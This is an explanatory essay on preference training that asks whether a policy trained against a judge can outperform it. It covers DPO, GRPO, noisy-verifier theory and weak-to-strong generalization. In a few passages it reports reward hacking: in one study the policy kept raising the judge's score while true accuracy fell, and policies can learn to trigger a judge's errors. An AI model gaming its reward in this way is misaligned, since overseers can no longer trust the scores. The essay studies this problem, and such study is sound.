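# Can a Policy Trained on a Judge's Preferences Exceed That Judge?

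## What it means to exceed a judge, and how judges train policies

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model writes answers, a judge rates them, and an algorithm makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The judge may be a person, a reward model (a network fitted to people's choices), another language model with grading instructions, or a program that checks answers. The model being trained is called the policy, and is easiest to think of as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

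In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) chose Mistral Nemo, a multilingual model that writes poor Norwegian, as the judge and had it grade another model's Norwegian answers from one to ten. They then trained that other model towards its higher-graded answers. When native speakers compared the fluency of the trained model and the judge, the trained model won 91.8% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win.

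We need two measurements to tell when a policy has become better than the judge that trained it and when it only looks better to that judge. True quality is how good an answer is by the standard the training was for, measured independently of the judge. The judge score is the rating the judge gives. The difference matters in practice because AI judges are most useful on tasks with no answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect that developers may come to use each generation of models to judge the next, more capable one.

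### Three comparisons and a baseline

"Better than its judge" can mean at least three things, and Kenton and colleagues measured something relevant to each. They trained a policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the policy's reward was the share of votes that said it was. The researchers measured true quality with an answer key that was not used in this training.

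The most natural comparison is between the policy and the judge as writers. Both answer the same prompts, and an independent measure determines whose answers are better. Flash Lite, the judge, solved 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy peaked at 72.6%, so it exceeded its judge as a writer. The Norwegian result also comes from this kind of comparison.

Another comparison is whether the policy is right more often than the judge's labels, meaning the verdicts or answers it learned from. This is hard to measure. Kenton and colleagues tracked the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it, so it can't be compared directly with the policy's 72.6%. Even plain accuracy would mislead, because a verdict is either yes or no, while a problem has countless possible solutions. If a policy solves one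 problem in ten, a judge that rejects everything is right 90% of the time but gives the policy nothing to learn from. The comparison is straightforward only when the labels are answers to the question, as when a small model labels multiple-choice questions and a larger one learns from the labels.

The judge's score for a policy is a separate measure from the policy's accuracy. In the mathematics runs, the score kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the policy raises its score through the judge's errors without raising true quality. Somebody watching only the score would have thought the policy was still improving. Finding the 72.6% accuracy peak required the answer key, so a developer without one could not have known when to stop training.

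None of these comparisons shows what the training contributed, because the policy may have been better than the judge before training began. Measuring that contribution requires comparing the trained policy with the starting policy. In the mathematics study, the policy started slightly below the judge's level and passed it during training. In the Norwegian study, the starting policy already scored well above the judge. On an automatic fluency scale, the judge scored 67.0, the starting policy 87.5 (measured in a companion run with another judge), and the trained policy 92.2. Samuel and colleagues attribute the remaining rise to the policy no longer lapsing into English. Their result is good evidence that training with a less fluent judge need not make a fluent policy worse, but much weaker evidence that it can make a policy fluent.

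### From verdicts to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given answers. The resulting model is usually the starting policy. It receives a prompt x and writes two answers, and a judge picks the better one. The two answers form a preference pair, with the better one marked chosen and the other rejected.

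Choices have to become numbers before an algorithm can maximise them. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 means the better answer wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing.

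A reward model is then a network, often the starting policy with one extra layer that outputs a single number, fitted to make the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice the fitting minimises

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

averaged over all pairs. The fitted network can score answers that nobody has ranked. From here on there are really two judges, the people and the network fitted to their choices, and the policy only ever meets the second. Its scores carry the people's mistakes along with mistakes of its own.

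Other kinds of judge do not need this fitting. The Norwegian judge gave a grade directly. In the mathematics study, six favourable votes out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, treats training against a program, such as a unit test, as a separate branch from preference tuning against a learned judge. The last step is much the same for all these judges.

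That step is reinforcement learning: the policy writes answers, receives scores, and shifts towards what scored well. Left to itself it would chase the score anywhere, so the usual objective charges it for drifting from the starting policy. Write p(y | x) for the probability the policy gives an answer and p₀(y | x) for the probability under the starting policy. Training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀).

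The KL divergence is the average of log(p / p₀) over answers the policy itself writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on two grounds. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In the simplest arrangement the judge is fixed, meaning that it does not change while the policy trains.

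### The optimum

This objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy q gives each answer the probability

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out briefly, takes two steps. Substituting q into the objective turns it into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ q). The first term does not depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when p equals q. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the score as the evidence.

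An invented prompt with three possible answers shows how the reweighting works:

| Answer | Starting probability | Judge score | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 29% | 3% |
| B | 25% | 2 | 29% | 8% |
| C | 5% | 4 | 42% | 89% |

Answer C starts out rare and becomes the policy's most likely answer. Li and Liu (2026) give the condition for one answer to overtake another in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. The score advantage divided by β must exceed the logarithm of the ratio of starting probabilities. C scores 3 points higher than A, and A starts 14 times as likely. Since log 14 ≈ 2.64, C overtakes A for any β below about 1.14. A small change in β or in the scores can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability, even though the policy could write the answer from the start.

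In the formula, the candidate answers and their starting probabilities come from the starting policy, and the judge affects only r. There is no term for what the judge would have written. If Mistral Nemo would have written a clumsy sentence that the starting policy almost never produces, that sentence stays rare unless Mistral Nemo also scores it highly. If the judge gives two answers the same score, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

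The formula describes an optimum that real training only approaches. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, but Li and Liu point out that an answer matters only if it turns up within a realistic amount of sampling.

A judge that influences a policy only through its scores can still pass on more than its opinion of quality. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a policy can pick up a judge's traits from scores alone, such as a preference for one animal over another. In one sloth-versus-lemur setting, six of eight pairs of training runs moved in the judge's direction, even under a form of reward that kept the policy close to its starting point. In some other settings the effect reversed. This is compatible with the formula, since a trait that affects the scores is part of r.

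### DPO, iterative DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the score gives r(x, y) = β · log(q(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores on one prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a loss that a program can compute from the policy's own probabilities:

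loss = −log σ( β · log[p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − β · log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)] ).

The method compares how much more likely the chosen answer has become since the start of training with how much more likely the rejected one has become, and widens the difference. Each training step raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and the step is larger when the policy currently orders the pair wrongly. The method needs only one bit per pair from the judge, indicating which answer won.

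Training is on-policy when the current policy generated the answers it learns from. DPO does not require this, so a developer can train on old comparisons between other models' answers. This is convenient, but it weakens the claim that the answers come from the policy, because raising the probability of another model's chosen answer is partly imitation.

Iterative DPO brings the method closer to that. In the version that *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes, developers first fit a preference model to an existing set of pairs. Then each round runs as follows:

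1. The current policy writes K answers to each prompt.
2. The preference model picks out the most and the least preferred.
3. DPO trains the policy on these fresh pairs.
4. The updated policy writes the answers for the next round.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the number of training steps between refreshes of the answers as adjustable, with a refresh at every step being fully online. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this fully online version, with new pairs at every step, online DPO. Fresh answers seem to be worth the extra work. In the preference-distillation paper, iterative DPO had consistently higher win rates against the SFT model than offline DPO did.

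*DeepSeekMath* (2024) found a similar pattern with a simpler method that trains only on correct answers. Sampling from the current policy made little difference early in training, when that policy still resembled the starting one, but a clear difference later.

The same paper introduced GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which drops pairs altogether. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the judge scores each, and every answer receives an advantage:

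advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a judge gives four answers scores of 3, 5, 6 and 10. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.55, so the advantages are −1.18, −0.39, 0 and +1.57. Training makes every token of the fourth answer more likely and every token of the first two less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The third answer contributes nothing, even though 6 might be a good score. A harsher judge that subtracted two points from every score would produce the same advantages. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only the drift penalty, which GRPO adds to the loss separately.

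### Imitation and the ceiling argument

The old, intuitive argument that a student cannot surpass its teacher has a clear basis when the student only imitates. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of every token in the teacher's answers, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that it weights good and bad tokens equally. The loss is smallest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's, so a student that imitates perfectly makes the teacher's mistakes as often as the teacher does.

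Another example with invented numbers shows the contrast. Suppose a teacher makes a grammatical slip in 30% of its answers and the starting policy makes it in 10%. A policy that imitates the teacher perfectly will make the slip 30% of the time. Now suppose the teacher acts as a judge instead, with β = 0.5 and everything else about the answers scoring equally. If the judge can't detect the slip, the policy's rate stays at 10%. If it deducts one point for the slip, the optimal policy's rate falls to about 1.5%, regardless of the teacher's own 30% rate. If it adds one point for the slip, the rate rises to about 45%, which is worse than the result of imitation.

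*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, draws much the same distinction. It says that a model fine-tuned on people's written answers is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators" and also learns from the badly written answers. But people can usefully compare two answers even when they could not have written either one. The report also credits preference training for the cases where language models outperform human annotators, though this is a conjecture and the report did not isolate the effect.

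People nonetheless often make the ceiling argument about preference training too. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, warn that reward models built from human preferences may be "bottlenecked by human performance level". *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) repeats the worry in terms of evaluators' cognitive limits. The second wording is better because any limit a judge imposes comes from what it can tell apart and what it wrongly rewards. Human performance, meaning how well people write or solve problems, is not part of the objective. It matters only to the extent that people who cannot solve a problem also cannot recognise a solution, and experiments are needed to find out how far that is true.

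Whether a policy is trained by imitation or reinforcement learning does not by itself determine whether it has a ceiling. Li and Liu point out that the imitation loss does not specify where its examples come from. The examples can be a stronger model's answers, the results of a long search, or the model's own attempts after a checker has removed the failures. In the last case, the model is trained with an imitation loss, but the information comes from a judge.

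On-policy distillation is also a mixed case. The student writes the answers, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given each token. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this is the drift-penalised objective with β = 1, where the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to a reference model's. With that score, the formula for the optimum gives the teacher's own distribution, so the student is trained towards copying its teacher even though it writes all the answers.

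Yang and colleagues then multiplied the score by 1.25, which moves the target past the teacher in the direction the teacher had moved from the reference model. On four mathematics benchmarks, the teacher averaged 46.0%, the ordinary distilled student 46.5% and the student with the scaled score 48.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%. The gain is small, and a factor of 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the results. The setting was also favourable, because the teacher was the student's own starting model after reinforcement learning. With a much larger teacher averaging 59.7%, the same method took a four-billion-parameter student to 45.3%. Still, in the first setting, changing the score put the student above its teacher without any change to the models.

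Even in plain imitation, only a perfect imitator is necessarily limited to its teacher's performance. Real students copy imperfectly and may fail to copy some of the teacher's mistakes.

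## Theory: when a student corrects its judge's errors

A student that copies its judge imperfectly can lose the judge's good decisions as easily as the judge's mistakes. Theorists have found several sets of conditions under which the student loses mostly the mistakes. Small changes to these conditions can reverse the conclusion, so the assumptions come before each result below.

### Averaging

Suppose 101 people vote on yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. With three such voters, the majority is right only 65% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as more people vote. If all 101 people instead make their mistakes on the same 40% of questions, the vote on those questions is unanimous and wrong. The majority is then right only 60% of the time, and adding more voters who make the same mistakes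 doesn't change that.

Real judges fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe the overlap in their errors with an effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, cites a finding that nine frontier language models acting as judges count as about two effective votes. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited panel would count as fewer than 2.3 independent votes.

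Preference training can average out errors in the same way, because a reward model fits one set of scores to many comparisons. If people independently pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry score gap that matches their choices is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If a policy starts with even odds between the two answers and trains to the optimum with β = 0.1, its odds of giving the better answer grow by a factor of exp(4.1). It then gives that answer about 98% of the time, while people pick it only 60% of the time. But if 60% of people share a bias toward the worse answer, the policy gives the worse answer about 98% of the time.

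*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines what a student that only imitates can gain from averaging several experts. It assumes that a randomly chosen expert labels each training example and that the student fits unlimited data perfectly. The student's distribution over outputs then equals the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best expert's.

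The gain comes from lowering the student's sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. At temperature 1, the student samples from the distribution it learned, and near 0 it almost always gives the most likely output. Always giving the most likely output amounts to holding a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that the student outperforms every expert at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always giving its most likely output.

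They prove that this works in two cases, illustrated here with invented numbers. The first case is a single expert who makes random mistakes. Suppose a chess player finds the best move 64% of the time and otherwise plays one of nine other moves, each 4% of the time. A perfect imitator does the same, but at a temperature near zero it finds the best move every time.

In the second case the experts know different things. Suppose one player is perfect in openings and plays randomly in endgames, another is the reverse, and every position has ten legal moves. On an even mix of openings and endgames, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. Their average gives the best move a 55% probability in every position and each alternative only 5%, because the player who is guessing spreads its choices evenly over all ten moves. A low temperature therefore again makes the student perfect.

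To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on records of games from the chess server Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a rating cap. It learned only to predict the next character of the record, without being given the rules or told which moves were good. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent scores over 90% of the available points in their games, so the model with the cap of 1000 was much stronger than the players it learned from.

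The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions, as one would expect if it mainly removes blunders.

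This is a clear case of students exceeding their teachers, but the teachers produced the games rather than judging them. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as denoising and say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert or reason in new abstract ways.

### A judge with random errors

In reinforcement learning, the judge gives verdicts on the policy's own answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what happens when GRPO trains a policy on verdicts that are often wrong. Their basic model covers a single prompt and assumes the following:

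- Every answer is either good or bad, and the policy sometimes writes each kind.
- The judge accepts or rejects each answer, and its errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is truly good.
- The policy learns from fresh answers of its own in small steps, with no drift penalty.
- Luck in sampling averages out.

Let p be the probability that the policy writes a bad answer, a the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of bad answers that it accepts. The difference J = a − b is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses.

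1. An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The average reward is therefore q = (1 − p)a + pb = a − Jp, and its standard deviation is s = √(q(1 − q)).
2. Under GRPO, good answers therefore have an average advantage of (a − q)/s = Jp/s, and bad answers have (b − q)/s = −J(1 − p)/s. The gap between them is J/s.
3. Training acts on the log-odds of a bad answer, log(p / (1 − p)). Averaging over both kinds of answer, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives a push of −p(1 − p) · J/s.
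4. A small change in the log-odds changes p itself by p(1 − p) times as much.

With η as the learning rate, the share of bad answers therefore changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)².

J is the only factor after the minus sign that can be zero or negative, so its sign determines whether bad answers become more or less common. Bad answers eventually disappear if J is positive and replace the good ones if J is negative. If J is zero, the policy has no tendency to move either way.

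A judge that accepts 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones has J = 0.4. If half the policy's answers are good, the judge's verdicts are right 70% of the time. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 40 good ones and 20 bad ones, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are good. If the policy learned in each round to write answers like the accepted ones, the good share of accepted answers would rise to 80% in the next round, then 89%, then 94%. Each round doubles the odds that an answer is good, because the judge is twice as likely to accept a good answer as a bad one. GRPO moves in smaller steps but in the same direction, and the share of good answers tends to 100%. At that limit every answer is good, but the judge still rejects a fifth of them.

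So in this model, a judge whose labels are never more than 80% accurate can train a policy that is always right.

The judge's errors slow training. By the equation, training with this judge moves 41% as fast as training with a perfect one when half the answers are good, and 8% as fast when only 1% are good. Random errors do the most damage on hard prompts because a reliable judge would accept few answers there, and those few would stand out sharply.

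With a drift penalty, the judge's random errors also lower the final share of good answers. They shrink a good answer's average score advantage from 1 to J, so by the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the odds of a good answer by exp(J/β). With β = 0.2 and an even start, training ends at 99% good answers with a perfect judge and 88% with the judge with J = 0.4. Rad and colleagues find that GRPO similarly settles at a share of bad answers between the starting share and zero.

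### The experiment and the assumption of independence

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, without a drift penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

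| Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory. Training with a judge that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the policy, while training with a judge slightly worse than random guessing ruined it.

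Other parts of the theory are less secure. Rad and colleagues predict that for any J above zero, errors slow the policy's learning without changing where it ends up, which they summarise as "rate, not fate". In the experiment, the noisier runs finished lower, and 1,410 steps were too few to show whether they would have caught up. Even the run with perfect verdicts ended at 20.8% on the validation problems, while the equation predicts 100% for a single training prompt. The validation problems were new to the policy, and the equation doesn't cover how learning on one prompt carries over to another.

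The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much larger than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues point to a possible cause in the training software, which gave no reward to answers over the length limit. A failing policy may write longer answers, which would have pushed the effective J down further.

The two runs with J = 0.3 also differed, and the lenient judge, which wrongly accepts bad programs, did more harm than the strict judge, which wrongly rejects good ones. The early stage of learning explains this better than the final-stage results that Rad and colleagues link it to. On a prompt where 87% of answers are bad, the advantage gap J/s is about 1.6 for the strict judge and 0.7 for the lenient one. The final-stage results imply the opposite, that bad answers should die out faster when the judge never rejects a good one.

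The biggest assumption is that errors are random, which the researchers guaranteed here by flipping results themselves. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured the errors of rule-based checkers on about 25,000 groups of eight mathematics answers. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so by the effective-votes formula eight answers counted as about 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may come from shared difficulty and from shared answer formats, such as fractions, which some checkers misread.

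This clustering matters because a judge's average J can be positive even if its J is negative on some prompts. Suppose that on three quarters of prompts a judge accepts every good answer and 20% of bad ones, while on the rest it accepts 20% of good answers and every bad one. Overall it accepts 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, like the judge in the earlier example. But a policy that learns each prompt separately becomes perfect on three quarters of them and always wrong on the rest, where the judge's errors outnumber its correct verdicts and so don't average out.

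In practice, what a policy learns from one prompt affects its answers to others, and this can help it overcome incorrect rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv that reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. The policy apparently learned a general skill from the correctly rewarded questions that outweighed the effect of the reversed ones. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4 on average. The outcome evidently also depends on the policy's own tendencies, which J does not measure.

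The evidence from naturally occurring errors is mixed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used unit tests that accepted some wrong programs but still favored correct ones on average, so J was positive. As the theory predicts, training did not amplify the wrongly accepted programs in any of the three model families. The theory also predicts that these programs should die out, but their share declined in only one family and stayed flat in the other two, even in runs twice as long. Experiments with planted errors show that the outcome can be much worse when a policy can learn to trigger a judge's errors.

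### Errors the student cannot represent

A judge can also supply answers or scores for the student to imitate. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, fine-tuned on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, outperformed GPT-2 on a range of tasks. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. In this setting, the student can correct even systematic errors if it cannot reproduce them.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the best-known result of this kind. They assume that:

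- The task is to predict a number, and error means the average squared difference.
- The set of functions that the student can learn is convex, so that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. This holds if training changes only the last linear layer of a network.
- The set contains the truth.
- The student finds the function in the set that comes closest to the judge's labels over the whole population of inputs.

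Under these assumptions,

student's error ≤ judge's error − disagreement between student and judge.

The trained student's error is lower than the judge's by at least the amount by which the two still differ after training. If the judge's error is 0.30 and the student still differs from the judge by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

In the proof, each function is a point, and the average squared difference between two functions is the squared distance between them. Let W be the judge, T the truth, and S the student, which is the point in the convex set nearest to W. If the angle at S between the directions to W and T were less than 90 degrees, a short step from S towards T would lead to a point closer to W. That point would also be in the set, because the set is convex, so S would not be the nearest point. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees. If it is exactly 90 degrees,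 the squared distance from W to T equals the sum of the other two squared distances, and if it is wider, the squared distance from W to T is larger than that sum. Rearranging gives the inequality.

A hypothetical judge's scores contain two errors, a bonus for long answers and a quirk that depends on whether the word count is odd or even. The student's internal features represent length but not whether the word count is odd, so the student learns the bonus but not the quirk. The bonus contributes 0.20 to the judge's error, and the quirk contributes 0.10.

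Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely tracked the disagreement, both in synthetic tasks and when they trained models to predict properties of molecules. The inequality held less exactly. On one molecular dataset with eight weak judges, every student's measured error was higher than judge error minus disagreement, though the judge with the smallest such difference still produced the best student. Their second theorem, which drops the weakest assumptions, allows for these gaps by adding a term that grows with √ε, where ε is the error of the best function the student could learn. An ε of 0.01 gives √ε = 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain in the example above.

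A student's disagreement with its judge counts as improvement only when the student can represent the truth, or come close to it. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the one with better features supplied the labels, disagreement measured how much worse the student was than its judge.

The original theorem also doesn't cover classification or most full fine-tuning of neural networks, where the set of learnable functions isn't convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. For nonconvex sets, they let the student be a weighted average of k models and obtained a similar result, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

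### Errors the student could copy but doesn't

A powerful network can represent almost any error, so a theory that relied only on the student being unable to represent the judge's errors would hardly apply to large language models. In other results, students could copy the judge's mistakes but don't, because of how they train or what data they see.

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a linear model that removes every other advantage the student might have. The student has the same capacity as its teacher, follows the same training rule and trains to completion. It can still beat the teacher if the number of teacher-labelled examples falls within certain limits. If there are too few, the student learns too little of the truth, but if there are too many, it can also learn the teacher's noise. The limits depend on the noise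 and the structure of the data, and in some settings there is no upper limit below the size of the model. Earlier theories filter out the noise in a comparable way by stopping training early or penalising complicated solutions more heavily.

How much error a filter like this can remove depends on the type of error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates a teacher's error into variance, which comes from the particular sample it was trained on, and bias, which would remain in an average over many samples. When variance dominates, a student can always improve on the rate at which the teacher's error shrinks with more data. Reducing bias requires more specific conditions. Similarly, combining votes cancels the voters' independent mistakes but not the ones they share.

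Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that in a favourable case the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error falls tenfold, the student's falls a hundredfold. They also identify conditions under which the student improves less or not at all. All of these results concern simple networks, mostly ones in which training adjusts only the final layer.

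In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) offer an explanation for classification based on how the student treats similar examples. Their judge is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it uses "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if it uses "horrible" more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that sees only word counts can learn this rule exactly, including its errors. A student built on SentenceBERT, a network that places sentences with similar meanings close together, has trouble doing so. To copy the rule's wrong label for a negative review that contains "incredible", it would have to treat that review differently from paraphrases that the rule labels correctly.

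The theorem makes two conditions out of this. The first is robustness: the student must usually give an example and its neighbours, such as paraphrases, the same label. The second is expansion, which Lang and colleagues measure with a number c. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled examples within a class. Its neighbours must include a large enough share of the class's mislabelled examples, namely more than c times the share of correctly labelled examples that the set contains. If the judge mislabels a share α of the class and the student is perfectly robust, then, provided the student fits the labels well enough,

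student's error ≤ disagreement with the judge + α(1 − 1.5c).

If the judge mislabels 20% of examples, c is 0.8, and the student disagrees with 18% of the labels, then the student's error is at most 0.18 − 0.04, or 14%. More disagreement raises this bound but lowers the one from Charikar and colleagues, because this theorem covers any student that fits the labels well enough, including one whose disagreements are its own mistakes.

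Lang and colleagues tested the film-review example and estimated c from generated paraphrases. Among negative reviews that received a label, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% across five training runs. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. The estimated c was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the student corrected the rule's errors where the theory predicted it would. The student also did far better than chance on reviews that contained neither word, with worst-case errors of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. The test covered only one task and one student, and the researchers could only approximate c because computing it exactly is intractable.

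*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and suggests that expansion comes from examples containing both an easy pattern that the judge can use and a harder one that only the student can. The judge labels these examples correctly from the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them. The student can then apply the hard pattern where the easy one is missing or misleading.

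### Knowledge the student already has

Most of these theories treat the student's internal features as given. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined how training might elicit a feature when the student is itself a reward model. They describe the true reward as a sum of parts, one for each task, each depending on a single direction in the input space. From pretraining, the student has the small subspace that contains the target task's direction, but not the direction itself. The weak model is a small network that has nearly found that direction.

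The student trains on a transformed version of the weak model's scores, using inputs that fall mostly within the subspace. Awano and Suzuki prove that a fixed fraction of the student's neurons for that task come to align with the correct direction. The number of steps this takes grows roughly as the subspace's dimension to the power 1.5 and does not depend on the size of the much larger input space. The student thus learns from the weak model's scores which part of its own existing knowledge to use.

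It is less clear whether the student exceeds the weak model. The theorem can't guarantee an alignment error below a floor that depends partly on the weak model's own errors. Awano and Suzuki call the student better because it also keeps its other skills, which the specialised weak model never had. In their simulation, ordinary fine-tuning pulled the neurons for a second, related task towards the target direction, while training with the weak model left them in place. This comparison favours training with the weak model, because ordinary fine-tuning drew its inputs from the whole space and used untransformed labels. The proof also covers only the network's first layer, so it shows that the student finds the right feature but not that its final reward scores are accurate.

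All the positive results depend on errors that the student cannot or does not reproduce, because the errors are random, its features can't express them or training filters them out. The student must also already have the relevant knowledge or be able to reach it. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the policy must already write some good answers. The set of functions in the misfit inequality must contain the truth or come close to it. Lang and colleagues' result requires a student that already recognises paraphrases, and Awano and Suzuki's requires one that already has information about where to look. Imitating several experts is a partial exception because the experts can supply the knowledge between them, but their correct answers must then outnumber each particular mistake.

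The judge's accuracy alone doesn't show whether these conditions hold. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) generalises the misfit result to several weak judges and a linear student. In one example, the judges' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether most of the judges' error lies outside what the student can represent.

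Collecting more of the judges' labels may not show whether a student is more accurate than its judge. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, judges' labels and trained students, but different correct labels. In one, the student trained on the first judge's labels has a squared error 3 lower than that judge's, and in the other its error is 1 higher. Without further assumptions, a developer needs some correct labels to tell which situation applies.

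## Theory: what a fixed judge cannot teach

The gains in the previous section required a judge that favours better answers often enough and a student that can already produce some good answers, or has the means to find them. When either condition fails, more training against the same judge doesn't compensate. Some of these limits are theorems about any training method, while others hold only for an idealised policy.

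### Answers the judge cannot tell apart

Suppose the judge gives two answers to a prompt the same score, although one is better. By the formula for the optimum, the odds between them remain the same as in the starting policy, whatever the value of β. If the judge scores the worse answer 0.1 higher, the odds of that answer over the better one grow by a factor of exp(0.1 / β). Optimising harder, by lowering β, makes the mistake more frequent, since this factor rises from 2.7 at β = 0.1 to almost 150 at β = 0.02.

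Suppose that two worlds share the same prompts, starting policy and judge scores but differ in which answer is better, as in the pair that Li and Cai constructed. Any training algorithm that learns about quality only through the judge receives identical inputs in both worlds, so it produces the same policy. If that policy chooses the better answer 70% of the time in one world, it does so 30% of the time in the other.

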